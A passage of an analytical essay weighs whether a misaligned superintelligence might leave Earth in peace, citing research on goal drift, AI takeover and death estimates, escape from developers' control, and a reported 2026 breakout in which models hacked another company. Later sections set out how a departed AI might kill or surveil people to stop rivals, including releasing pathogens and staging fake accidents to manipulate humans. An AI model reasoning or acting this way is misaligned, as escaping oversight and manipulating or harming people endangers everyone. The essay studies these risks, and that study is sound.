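Some agents keep acting because they can't tell that they have finished. *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System* (2025) describes a phone-operating agent that was supposed to turn on Bluetooth but kept switching it on and off. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) examines agents that repeat the same cycle of actions indefinitely because their programmers set no effective limit. These agents are a little like the red-car system, which is never certain that it has succeeded, but they repeat themselves out of incompetence, so a more capable agent should do it less.

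Stroganov's *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) comes closest to Menezes's scenario. He gave six language models from 2024 and 2025 tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers, and let them declare when they were done. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in every run, Opus usually after one to three rounds. GPT-4o did so in only 11 per cent of its runs. When Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue past the usual limit of 20 rounds, it was still adding material after 101. Whether a model stopped depended more on the model than on whether he had asked it to become better, become happier or do as it liked.

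None of this resembles Menezes's collapse into inactivity. The values in the prompts, such as honesty and curiosity, stayed much the same even after a hundred revisions. But a prompt only influences a model, so rewriting one is very different from rewriting a utility function. The more useful result is that models of similar ability differ in how ready they are to stop, which suggests that developers can influence this readiness, whether or not it would last in a superintelligence.

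Two other findings point the other way. In *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of goal drift, the longer agents had pursued an instrumental goal, the further their stated goals moved from the original one. If more capable systems drifted in the same way, one with a modest goal might spend so long gathering resources for it that gathering them became the goal. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), agents with no task settled into cycles of reflection and planning that differed from model to model. However, the software kept prompting them to continue, so they had little opportunity to do nothing.

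There is also some evidence of agents taking too little. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports that groups left resources unused even though their members knew more had become available. Agents can do this because they are cautious or coordinate badly, so the result isn't evidence that they were content with what they had.

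### Where slight concern could come from

If a system always has a use for more energy, people need it to care about them at least a little, or to have another motive to act as if it did. Greenblatt expects misaligned systems to have such a motive and sees two possible sources for it.

A system might leave humans alone because it cares slightly about what they want. Humans care somewhat about what other creatures want, although nobody designed them to, and Greenblatt considers it reasonably likely that an AI would acquire a similar preference even if its developers did only the alignment work their business required. A commenter on his notes objected that this generalises from a single example, since minds that develop in other circumstances will have other desires. The commenter added that if slight concern for people arose so easily, alignment should be fairly easy too, because developers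 would only have to strengthen that concern.

The system might also keep people alive in exchange for something from somebody else. It might one day meet aliens who care about species like ours and would trade for humanity's survival. Greenblatt also includes *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can never communicate each do something for the other because each predicts that the other will do the same. For instance, a distant civilisation might set aside some of its resources for whatever the AI values because it predicts that the AI is sparing its humans in return. This requires the AI to accept such reasoning, as Greenblatt acknowledges, and somebody powerful to care about human survival.

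Other commenters doubted that the buyers would want what people want. Some buyers might prefer a perfect stored copy of humanity to a population that had changed over millions of years in poor conditions. An AI that didn't yet know who its customers were might scan everyone's brain and keep the scans because it could sell them to the widest range of buyers. Greenblatt replied that it would be rather surprising if the highest bidder wanted something as bad for humans as death.

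He places two limits on his argument. First, a tiny motive to spare people protects them only from dying as a by-product of industry. It wouldn't stop a system that needed to kill them to gain or keep power, or one that had some particular plan for them. Second, the system might never act on the motive. People and organisations are notoriously bad at acting on their smallest priorities, even when doing so would take almost no resources.

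### Slight preferences and small shares

The strongest objection to Greenblatt is that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending even a small share of one's resources on it. A commenter who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 would spend the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1 per cent of it on apples, unless they particularly wanted variety.

Two simple models show the difference. Suppose a system can reach a billion galaxies and sparing the Earth would cost it one of them. Let *x* be the number of galaxies it uses for its own project, *y* the number it gives up for the Earth, and *w* the weight it puts on the Earth, which is one billionth. The first system maximises a weighted sum:

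(1 − *w*)*x* + *w**y*

If this system moves one galaxy from the project to the Earth, it loses 0.999999999 and gains 0.000000001. It therefore gives the Earth nothing, and would give nothing even if it had a trillion galaxies. It would give the Earth a galaxy only if that were a better use of the galaxy than the project. *But why would the AI kill us?* applies much the same test. Soares writes that horses are still around because some people like having them, and that an AI would keep humans if it liked having them around more than it liked whatever it could make out of their bodies.

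The second system divides its budget in proportion to its weights. It spends *w* times a billion galaxies on the Earth, which is exactly one, and the Earth survives. One way to get this behaviour is through diminishing returns, where each extra galaxy adds less than the one before. If the system maximises

(1 − *w*) ln *x* + *w* ln *y*

its best division is the one where the last galaxy adds equally on both sides, so that (1 − *w*)/*x* = *w*/*y*. With a billion galaxies in total, *y* is again one. The two systems have the same weights and the same budget, and they differ only in how the value of galaxies adds up.

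Greenblatt replied that he wasn't assuming diminishing returns. By slight concern he means a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however large that amount is. He would call the fruit buyer's attitude to apples a slight preference, and he agrees that it wouldn't save anyone. His reply clarifies the terms but leaves open which attitude an AI would have. The commenter thought that proportional caring suits humans, and also minds that work like a parliament, where a small faction gets a small part of the budget. But it seemed to the commenter a poor fit for systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for reaching its objectives.

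The same commenter's second model concerns inconsistent systems. Suppose that each time a system considers the matter, there is a one-in-ten chance that it favours sparing the Earth. If a single decision settles it, the Earth has a one-in-ten chance. If sparing the Earth takes a long plan and the system reconsiders at six points, the chance that it favours sparing the Earth every time is one in a million. An AI system's answer when asked once what it would do is therefore weak evidence of what it would do over years of planning.

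In absolute terms, a system that values computation above all can seem to give up an enormous amount of it by leaving humans alone. One commenter estimates that a kilogram of matter could in principle perform at least 10³⁵ computing operations a second. If a person weighs 80 kilograms and needs a hundred times that weight in matter to live comfortably, every second of that person's life displaces about 10³⁹ operations. All the computers now in existence would take around three billion years to perform that many.

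Greenblatt answered that not every agent thinks only about the best final arrangement of matter. Even people with fairly utilitarian views, who judge actions by the total good they produce, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He asked whether humans who came across aliens living on another planet would kill them to build computers there. One respondent imagined aliens whose morality required them to turn themselves and their children into paperclips, and predicted that many humans would demand violent intervention. On this view, humans do respect the wishes of weaker creatures, but not when those wishes are repugnant enough, and an AI might find ours repugnant.

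Even proportional caring may not be enough if the system cares about too many things. If it had a trillion equally weighted concerns, each would get a trillionth of its resources. By Greenblatt's estimates, that share might be enough for uploads, but it would be about a thousand times too small to be sure of preserving the Earth.

People often show proportional caring, and a system trained on human writing might pick it up. But a powerful system could also have a real preference for human survival that never affects what it does. Evidence that an AI is somewhat kind would not distinguish these cases. That would require knowing whether the AI would still act on its kindness when doing so meant giving up something it values highly.

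### What a slightly concerned system would keep

A system with slight concern for humans may be hard to distinguish in practice from an indifferent one. One commenter expected most AIs made on Earth to prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical world without them, because humans are prominent in their training data. But the same AIs might prefer one more solar system full of computers to a solar system with people in it. Conversely, a system that spared people only in exchange for something from aliens would be fully indifferent to them, but they would be safe for as long as the exchange continued.

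When a system does act on its concern, the result depends on what exactly it cares about. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose for the sake of argument that an AI devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". They then list ways in which this could go wrong:

- The AI grants every wish within a small energy budget, until somebody wishes for the end of humanity.
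- It holds people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It counts all animals nearly equally as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them.
- It moves everyone's mind into a simulation and leaves them to themselves, and the first person to master the simulated world rules it until the stars die out.

They offer these as illustrations, not predictions. They expect some distortion of this kind because a system's preferences affect one another. People who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity would probably want to change some things too. It might also accept a substitute. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes pointed out that a plush toy can satisfy some of the desire for a pet, and that an imitation of humanity that takes few resources might satisfy an AI.

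Greenblatt finds a more considerate kind of concern plausible. If a system keeps people alive at all, he expects it to do so largely because they want to stay alive, so it would have little reason to do something to them that they regard as death. A rule against uploading people without their consent when there is a better option seems natural to him, and keeping their bodies alive would take only slightly more resources. Yudkowsky and Soares think that respecting people's wishes in the right way is so specific an attitude that an AI is unlikely to acquire it by accident, whereas Greenblatt considers it one of the more obvious forms that concern for other agents could take.

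Concern for people's lives would still not lead a system to leave them alone, since it could keep everyone alive in shelters while its industry wrecked the planet. For people to go on living as they do in the asteroid story, the system would also have to care about their freedom to stay where they are and about the oceans and farmland they depend on.

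## What could happen on Earth after a system leaves

If the system leaves and everyone survives, what happens next depends mainly on whether it tries to stop people from building another superintelligence. Laboratories can try again if it doesn't, but if it does, people are exposed to whatever methods it uses. In either case, people first have to manage without the system.

### Losing a system that people relied on

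In the asteroid story, the system earned its money through ordinary contracts, so some of its customers may have come to depend on it. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, gives a reason to expect this. A machine industry in space would need precision components, specialised tools and spare parts from Earth for a long time, perhaps decades. A system that planned to leave would therefore benefit from cooperating with people until it could make these things itself.

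During that time the system needs Earth less each year, but people may come to depend on it more. Cappelen and colleagues expect people to build AI more deeply into their private lives, culture and economy as it improves. The system could then become able to leave at about the time when people could least do without it.

Turchin and Denkenberger describe a similar loss, in which an AI that runs the world halts because of a technical fault. Everything it controls would stop too, possibly including critical infrastructure and brain implants, although some of its robots might keep running without supervision, and military drones could start wars. A departing system could avoid all this by handing over its work gradually. An indifferent system would do so only if that helped its own plans, for example by giving people less reason to chase it.

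People have already lost access to AI systems suddenly, on a small scale. In 2026 Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026). Their users could turn to other companies' models, and access later came back. After a departure, people could likewise fall back on older AI systems, which would still exist, but they would lose the work that only the departed system could do. If it had been designing new drugs, those already in use would still work, but the power might fail if it had redesigned the grid and nobody else understood the controls.

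A country in that position would want a replacement quickly, and the obvious replacement would be another system like the one that left.

### Laboratories try again

Even without an emergency, Cappelen and colleagues expect laboratories to "get back to work", because a harmless departure gives them too little reason to stop. Indifference is therefore not an equilibrium, since laboratories still have reason to change the situation. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point about the AI that retires to the woods, and adds that if OpenAI did stop, Meta or a dozen startups would keep going.

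Turchin and Denkenberger point out that the owners of an escaped AI would probably still have its source code, so they could run it again with changes. They would especially want a change that made it stay.

Some invented numbers show what repeated attempts could lead to. They are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose each new superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance of leaving, a 30 per cent chance of destroying humanity and a 20 per cent chance of being aligned. Destruction ends the process, and so does alignment, if an aligned system protects people from later ones. After a departure, people always build another. Let *D* be the probability that the process eventually ends in destruction. Either the first system destroys humanity, or it leaves and people are back where they started:

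*D* = 0.3 + 0.5*D*

This gives *D* = 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 60 per cent. The other 40 per cent is the probability of alignment. Departure was the most likely result of any single attempt, but its probability as the final outcome is zero.

Now suppose that after each departure there is a probability *s* that people stop building superintelligences for good. The chance of destruction becomes

*D* = 0.3 / (1 − 0.5(1 − *s*))

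| Chance of stopping after each departure | Destroyed | Aligned | Left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| One in five | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| One in two | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Always | 30% | 20% | 50% |

Destruction is one and a half times as likely as alignment in every row, because a departure can delay either outcome but doesn't change their relative odds. Stopping after a departure lowers the risk of destruction by reducing the number of attempts, but even people who always stop face the 30 per cent risk from the first system.

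### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and have the same odds, that there are only three outcomes, that departed systems never interfere, and that a decision to stop is permanent.

Whether the systems' outcomes are independent makes a large difference. The 50 per cent may express uncertainty about whether the laboratories' methods always produce systems that leave or never do. If they always do, every new system leaves too. If they never do, the first system destroys humanity with a probability of 60 per cent. The overall chance of destruction is therefore half of 60 per cent, or 30 per cent, even if people never stop building.

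Laboratories would hardly repeat a method that kept losing them their product, however. Suppose that after the first departure they manage to train out leaving altogether. The 50 per cent that used to be departures has to go somewhere:

- If it all goes to alignment, the overall chance of destruction falls to 45 per cent.
- If it splits in the old ratio of three to two, the chance stays at 60 per cent.
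- If it all goes to destruction, the chance rises to 70 per cent.

The last case is worrying because a system that seeks energy and freedom from interference, but will not or cannot leave, has to look for both on Earth. A laboratory that stopped its systems from leaving, without changing the goals that led the first one to leave, could make its next system more dangerous than the first.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that people once imagined building AI in general as rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, but he argues that the risk depends on how developers build and test their systems. The model can include this effect. If safety work after the first departure cut the chance of destruction per attempt to 10 per cent and raised the chance of alignment to 40 per cent, the overall chance of destruction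 would be 40 per cent instead of 60.

The chance of stopping could also change, probably for the worse. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI as hardware spreads and algorithms improve. If people had a one-in-five chance of stopping after the first departure and none after that, the probability of destruction would be 54 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if the chance stayed at one in five.

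### Whether a departure would be a warning

A departure might frighten people into stopping AI research. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that an accident is more likely to lead to a ban on such research if it is large, if an AI system clearly caused it, and if small changes to the system could not easily have prevented it. An AI system would usually be the clear cause of a departure, but the accident would not count as large if nobody was hurt. Engineers would also be tempted to say that small changes could easily have prevented it, since they would only need to make the next system stay.

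Even a harmless event can affect how a technology develops. Cappelen and colleagues note that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant injured no one but greatly affected reactor building in the United States. But cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution kills about seven million, and nobody has banned cars or the sources of air pollution outright. Even the accidents that did change a technology have not kept it in check for anywhere near a thousand years, roughly the period a ban on superintelligence would have to cover.

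Yudkowsky and Soares are also sceptical about warnings, arguing in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* site, that a rogue superintelligence would leave no survivors to learn from its mistakes. Any useful warning would have to come from a much weaker AI, and people could blame the incident on that AI's weakness or on whoever misused it. A departure would be an exception, because people would see a superintelligence escape its makers' control and would survive to discuss it. That would make it better evidence than most warnings, though less shocking than a disaster.

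Yudkowsky and Soares also give reasons why good evidence might not be enough. The COVID pandemic did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, although scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak as its origin. By contrast, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, partly because some officials already wanted to. They conclude that a shock helps only if people in government have already prepared a response.

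Competition makes the response harder. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which an AI disaster would hurt the leader and the follower alike. Learning that the disaster would be worse gives neither of them a reason to let the other win, and a developer who thinks its own system is safer than its rival's may even speed up. Unlike such a disaster, a departure also takes away the winner's prize, so developers would have much less reason to race if they expected any superintelligence they built to leave. Cappelen and colleagues' prediction therefore depends on developers believing that they can make the next system stay.

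Events in 2026 give some idea of how developers and governments might react. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company paused parts of its training in response. By early September, OpenAI had released a stronger model. The July incident did real damage, which a peaceful departure would not.

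Proposals to slow the whole industry followed. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, but they did not ask to slow it yet. Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called for slower improvement in capabilities. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that by November, Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones.

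Such delays fall far short of a permanent halt. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of 60 days or more. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates that, in one model of AI progress, a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by about one month. Laboratories would continue their research with the previous AI system, which is only slightly weaker. In the calculation above, a delay between attempts changes the result only if people use the time to improve their odds. If a halt lasts for decades and then ends, the outcome still counts as rebuilding.

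Two other proposals come closer to stopping. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and then negotiating a slowdown with China, because making the risk very small would take many years. In *Today's AI safety posts*, Reece (2026) quotes Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people." A strict enough limit would rule out any system able to industrialise the asteroid belt, but Altman and Brockman expect the limits to change as confidence in safety grows.

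Amodei still considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, and the US government has objected to pausing for a reason that would still apply after a departure. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If an American company's superintelligence left, the United States would have lost its most powerful system while Chinese laboratories continued their work. A departure would give supporters of a treaty a much stronger case, but longer waiting periods and stricter tests seem more likely than a permanent halt.

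### The danger of a rival

The departed system may object strongly to what people build next, though the discussion so far assumes it won't. Nate Soares argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another if left unchecked. Even if people alone stood no chance against the first system, the second could be a serious opponent. The first system therefore has a reason to kill or confine people, even if it needs nothing from Earth and doesn't care what happens to them. He and Yudkowsky extend this argument in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement on satisfied AIs. A system content with a single galaxy would still want to keep it, and a rival might contest it.

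The system has the most reason to act quickly at the start. Turchin and Denkenberger guess that about a hundred teams might reach human-level AI within two years of one another. If their successes were spread evenly over that time, one team would succeed about every seven days, so the first system's lead might be short. These figures are rough and date from the late 2010s. The nearest rival could be a modified copy of the system, which the system's owners might use to hunt it down.

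A system only slightly more capable than people would be most threatened by a rival and would have few nonlethal ways to prevent one. Turchin and Denkenberger expect it to choose simple and brutal methods, such as provoking a nuclear war or releasing a pathogen, because it would have no time to find better ones. A system with more sophisticated technology, such as its own nanomachines, could probably take over the world without killing anyone.

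### Whether prevention requires killing

Potapov argues that a system can protect itself from people by ceasing to depend on them. His starting point is a model in which people may shut the system down in any period, and the system can pay a one-off price to end this threat by force. The following numbers are again only an illustration. Suppose the system produces one unit of whatever it wants each year and values each year's output at 95 per cent of the previous year's. With a 5 per cent yearly risk of shutdown, its future is worth

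1 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 10.3

With no risk, the system's future is worth 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20. Fighting people is then worthwhile if the system loses less than about 9.7 units by doing so. If it moves enough of its machinery off Earth to cut the yearly risk to 1 per cent, its future is worth about 16.8 without a fight, and fighting could add only 3.2 units. Potapov adds that a fight would be especially damaging in the early years, when the system still needs parts from Earth.

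This is a good reason to doubt that a system would have to fight people over the off switch. It is a weaker answer to Soares. Moving to Mars protects a system from an engineer with access to its power supply, but a rival superintelligence could go there too. Once the system has its own industry, it also no longer needs the people who might build that rival.

Even so, the system could prevent a rival without killing anyone. Cappelen and colleagues point out that training large AI models takes special chips that are scarce and very hard to make, so controlling the chips would control much of the research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how governments could check one another's compliance with limits on AI development. If governments might be able to do this, a superintelligence should find it easier. But Barnett's argument also applies here,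 because the system would have more places to watch as chips spread and algorithms improve.

The departing system might get people to do the monitoring for it. Cappelen and colleagues consider the possibility that AI systems persuade humanity to adopt a ban. They also consider a fake accident, in which people who want a ban make it look as if an AI had caused a disaster. A system on its way to the asteroids would have a motive to try either. People would then enforce the ban on one another, believing it was their own idea.

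Killing is therefore not the only way to prevent a rival, but an indifferent system would choose between methods only by how much effort they took and how well they worked. Surveillance would have to continue for as long as anyone could build a rival, and one failure might let a rival through, whereas killing everyone would only have to be done once. This supports Soares's view that killing would be easier, at least for a system that no longer needs anything from Earth and is sure of winning. Surveillance looks better for a system that still buys parts from people, or for one so far ahead that it would notice any rival before the rival could catch up.

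People could make surveillance look even better to the departed system by enforcing their own ban on superintelligence. A working ban would protect them from their own next attempt, and it might also protect them from the departed system, which would have less to guard against. But the system would have to trust the ban. Potapov notes that people may be unable to credibly promise continued cooperation, because their view of the threat can change. A treaty that one election could undo would not reassure a system planning for millions of years.

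### Life under a guard

If the system chooses surveillance, it leaves an "AI nanny" behind. Setting aside any future in space, how much people lost would depend on what the nanny banned. Cappelen and colleagues describe three possible bans, from narrowest to widest: AI more powerful than today's, all machine learning, or all artificial computation. They note that the narrowest ban has a fuzzy boundary. Human legislators would accept some fuzziness to keep useful technology, but an AI nanny that gave no weight to people's welfare could avoid it by banning computers.

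The first danger Turchin and Denkenberger raise is that people without AI would be less able to control other threats to their survival, above all engineered pathogens. This danger is serious under a wide ban on AI, but a narrow ban might leave people with a good deal of help. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a human agreement restricting frontier development would probably still allow people to use systems at least as powerful as today's. These systems could help detect an outbreak or design a vaccine, although they might fall behind if pathogen design kept improving and AI did not.

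Turchin and Denkenberger also warn that people confined to Earth could not build an effective defence against asteroids. A guard that allowed some spaceflight might still forbid such a defence, because a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards a factory. NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it, so people would lose an ability they have begun to develop. This danger is much less urgent than pathogens and becomes important only if the guard stays for a very long time, because asteroids large enough to threaten humanity's survival arrive many millions of years apart on average.

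The system's work in space brings dangers that the guard has no instruction to prevent. Besides shading the Earth, the system might expose it to dangerous radiation from its starships' exhaust. Turchin and Denkenberger don't estimate the dose, which would depend on the engines, where the ships started and which way they pointed. An indifferent system would not take a longer route to keep its exhaust away from Earth.

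If the system would sterilise the Earth in response to resistance, as Turchin and Denkenberger expect, everyone's safety would depend on the most reckless people, because a single basement laboratory could provoke the guard even if everyone else accepted it. Governments that understood this would have a strong reason to search for such laboratories themselves, and might become stricter than the guard.

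If a laboratory did get an aligned superintelligence past the guard, that could be dangerous too. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that a war between AIs could devastate the Earth's surface, and that an opponent could gain leverage over an AI that values human lives by threatening them. The departed system had no interest in people while nobody powerful cared about them, but once an aligned system did, the departed system could demand concessions from it by threatening to release a virus.

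The guard could also fail. Turchin and Denkenberger expect distant parts of a very large AI to be hard to control, because messages between them are slow, and suggest that some might rebel. A guard on Earth would be one of these distant parts. It might acquire goals of its own and start to rule, or it might stop working, perhaps centuries after the system leaves. Laboratories could then start building superintelligences again, with the first system too far away to intervene in time.

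## Estimating how likely such an outcome is

Most published estimates about advanced AI concern takeover, extinction or the number of deaths. They seldom mention departure, so at most they imply an upper limit on its probability. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 90 per cent, for example, can put the chance of a departure that people survive no higher than 10 per cent. That 10 per cent also has to cover aligned systems, bans on AI research and every other way of surviving.

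Figures for "p(doom)", the chance that advanced AI ends badly, are hard to use even as limits on the probability of this outcome. Globaia sorts them by four questions: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether people will lose control of it, and whether things will go very badly. In the asteroid story, the answer is clearly yes only for the question about losing control, because nobody can call the system back.

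Recent statements also differ in which outcome they cover. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several estimates of the chance of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts it above 10 per cent within a decade, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts it at about 50 per cent but gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who instead sees "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." A superintelligence's peaceful departure would be an irreversible loss of control, so it could fall under Christiano's warning but not under the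 three extinction estimates.

### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

Ryan Greenblatt's September 2025 notes for Redwood Research give a probability for each step. He asks what would happen to people if misaligned AIs took over, meaning they seized effectively all the power of civilisations that began on Earth. Power that AIs acquire through trade with people doesn't count if they largely keep their side of the deals. A system that conquered the Earth before leaving would therefore have taken over, but the asteroid system might not have, because it earned its money through ordinary contracts and then left.

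Greenblatt's definition of death includes scanning people's brains against their will and changing people so much that they are effectively someone else. Extinction means that the takeover leaves every human dead within 300 years.

He starts with deaths from industrial expansion:

| Step | Greenblatt's figure | Chance that people survive industrial expansion |
|---|---|---|
| The AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive | 85% | 85%, if the motive always suffices |
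| A slight motive doesn't suffice, for example because the AIs are impatient | 20% | 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% |
| The AIs may have a much stronger motive (a 30% chance), so failure is rarer | 15% instead of 20% | 0.85 × 0.85 = 72% |
| The AIs may not want to expand quickly | A small adjustment | About 75% |

That leaves about a 25 per cent chance that industry kills a large fraction of people, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone. The 15 per cent is the chance that the AIs have no motive to spare people, in which case Greenblatt expects everyone to die.

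He then adds two other causes of death. The first is that AIs might want to kill people or do something equally bad to them, perhaps because training left them with strange preferences about humans. He gives this an 8 per cent chance of causing many deaths and a 4 per cent chance of causing extinction. The second is that the takeover itself might be violent. If industry doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover to kill about 25 per cent of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone.

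If the three causes of extinction are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78 per cent. The chance of extinction is therefore about 22 per cent, which Greenblatt rounds to 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds roughly 25 percentage points to the expected share of people killed. He therefore expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AIs take over.

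The 75 per cent chance of avoiding extinction after a takeover includes cases where the superintelligence later leaves people in peace, keeps them in shelters on a ruined planet, or kills six billion people and stops. It is therefore a very loose upper limit on the chance of departure, and it applies only if a takeover has happened.

Greenblatt's result depends heavily on his first number, the 85 per cent chance he gives the slight motive. A commenter accepts the form of the argument but puts that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. If we replace 85 per cent with 12.5 per cent and keep his other numbers, the estimated chance of extinction rises from about 25 per cent to almost 90 per cent.

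The commenter puts the chance of a motive that comes from training at only about 1 per cent, because developers who instilled real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover too. This is a good point about any estimate that assumes a takeover, since takeovers are more likely where alignment went badly. The AIs that take over should therefore care less about people, on average, than AIs in general. A system that leaves without seizing power hasn't given the same evidence of bad alignment, so it may be more likely to care slightly about people.

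### Few deaths or nearly everyone

Another commenter on Greenblatt's notes thinks that a superintelligence will probably kill either very few people or almost everyone. The comment divides all futures into three groups:

- 29 per cent: humanity goes extinct, or a tiny fraction survives in zoo-like conditions.
- 8 per cent: a superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people.
- 63 per cent: it kills fewer than 1 per cent.

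These figures include futures without a takeover, so the 29 per cent is not comparable with Greenblatt's 25 per cent. The comment also gives an expected death toll of about 89 per cent of people if there is a takeover. This is consistent with the other figures if the chance of takeover is about 37 per cent, the sum of the first two groups. If almost everyone dies in the first group and half of all people die in the second, expected deaths given takeover are (29 + 4)/37, or 89 per cent.

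On this reading, the chance of extinction or near-extinction if AI takes over is 29/37, or 78 per cent. That is about three times Greenblatt's figure for extinction alone. The reading also implies that no takeover ends with fewer than 1 per cent of people dead, because the whole 63 per cent consists of futures without a takeover. That 63 per cent would have to include any harmless departure, along with aligned systems and futures in which nobody builds a superintelligence.

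The commenter argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and that the AI would then either lose early or exterminate them to end the threat. Armies, hospitals and power grids keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths rise very quickly. Airliner accidents show a similar pattern. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill about half the passengers.

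This seems right for an AI that wrecks the planet while people can still resist. It is less convincing for the asteroid system, whose factories grow where nobody lives. People would have little reason to fight until its collectors dimmed the Sun, and by then it might be too strong for them to threaten.

An alignment researcher's older best guesses are closer to Greenblatt's. The researcher puts the chance of takeover at 22 per cent and the chance that most humans die because of one at 11 per cent, so most humans would survive in half of takeovers. These estimates also don't count a system that simply leaves as a takeover. The researcher advises treating the percentages as having half a significant figure, since the same person might say 33 per cent one day and 66 the next.

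Yudkowsky and Soares consider any such survival a remote possibility. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They compare building a superintelligence to drinking poison, and argue that the chance of a brilliant doctor finding a miracle cure that leaves the drinker paralysed from the neck down is no reason to drink it. They give no probability for survival, and regard scenarios in which people survive as a distraction from the likely result.

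### Indifference as one layer of protection

Cappelen and colleagues calculate the chance of doom by multiplying the chances that each of their four survival stories fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If *t*, *c*, *a* and *o* are the chances that Technical Plateau, Cultural Plateau, Alignment and Oversight succeed when it is their turn, then

P(doom) = (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)

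Because departure belongs to the Alignment story, its probability can't exceed (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*)*a*. Cappelen and colleagues don't calculate this limit, but it follows from the figures they use for five imaginary forecasters:

| Forecaster | *t*, *c*, *a*, *o* | P(doom) | Upper limit on departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 6.25% | 12.5% |
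| Alignment fan | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 | 21.6% | 36% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 0.05, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 47.88% | 13.3% |
| Pessimist | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 65.61% | 8.1% |

The strong optimist has the lowest limit, because someone who expects a plateau thinks a superintelligence that could leave is unlikely to exist. The pessimist's limit is nine times as high. A low p(doom) is therefore not evidence that a person thinks AI will leave people alone.

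The limits are probably far above the true chance of departure, since *a* also covers systems that serve people or rule them without destroying them. If the alignment fan thinks one in ten successes of the Alignment story is a departure, the chance of departure is 3.6 per cent. The model doesn't help to choose that fraction.

Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's figures inappropriate and argue that a reasonable p(doom) is at least about 5 per cent. To get below that, someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 per cent chance of success would need to be at least 75 per cent confident that Alignment or Oversight would succeed. They also consider a hesitant pessimist, who gives each of the four stories a 5 to 25 per cent chance of success. They calculate that this person's p(doom) is between roughly 24 and 81 per cent, but the lower end should be 0.75⁴, or about 32 per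 cent.

### What researchers say in surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In one question, respondents divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects of advanced AI: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad. The survey gives human extinction as an example of an extremely bad effect.

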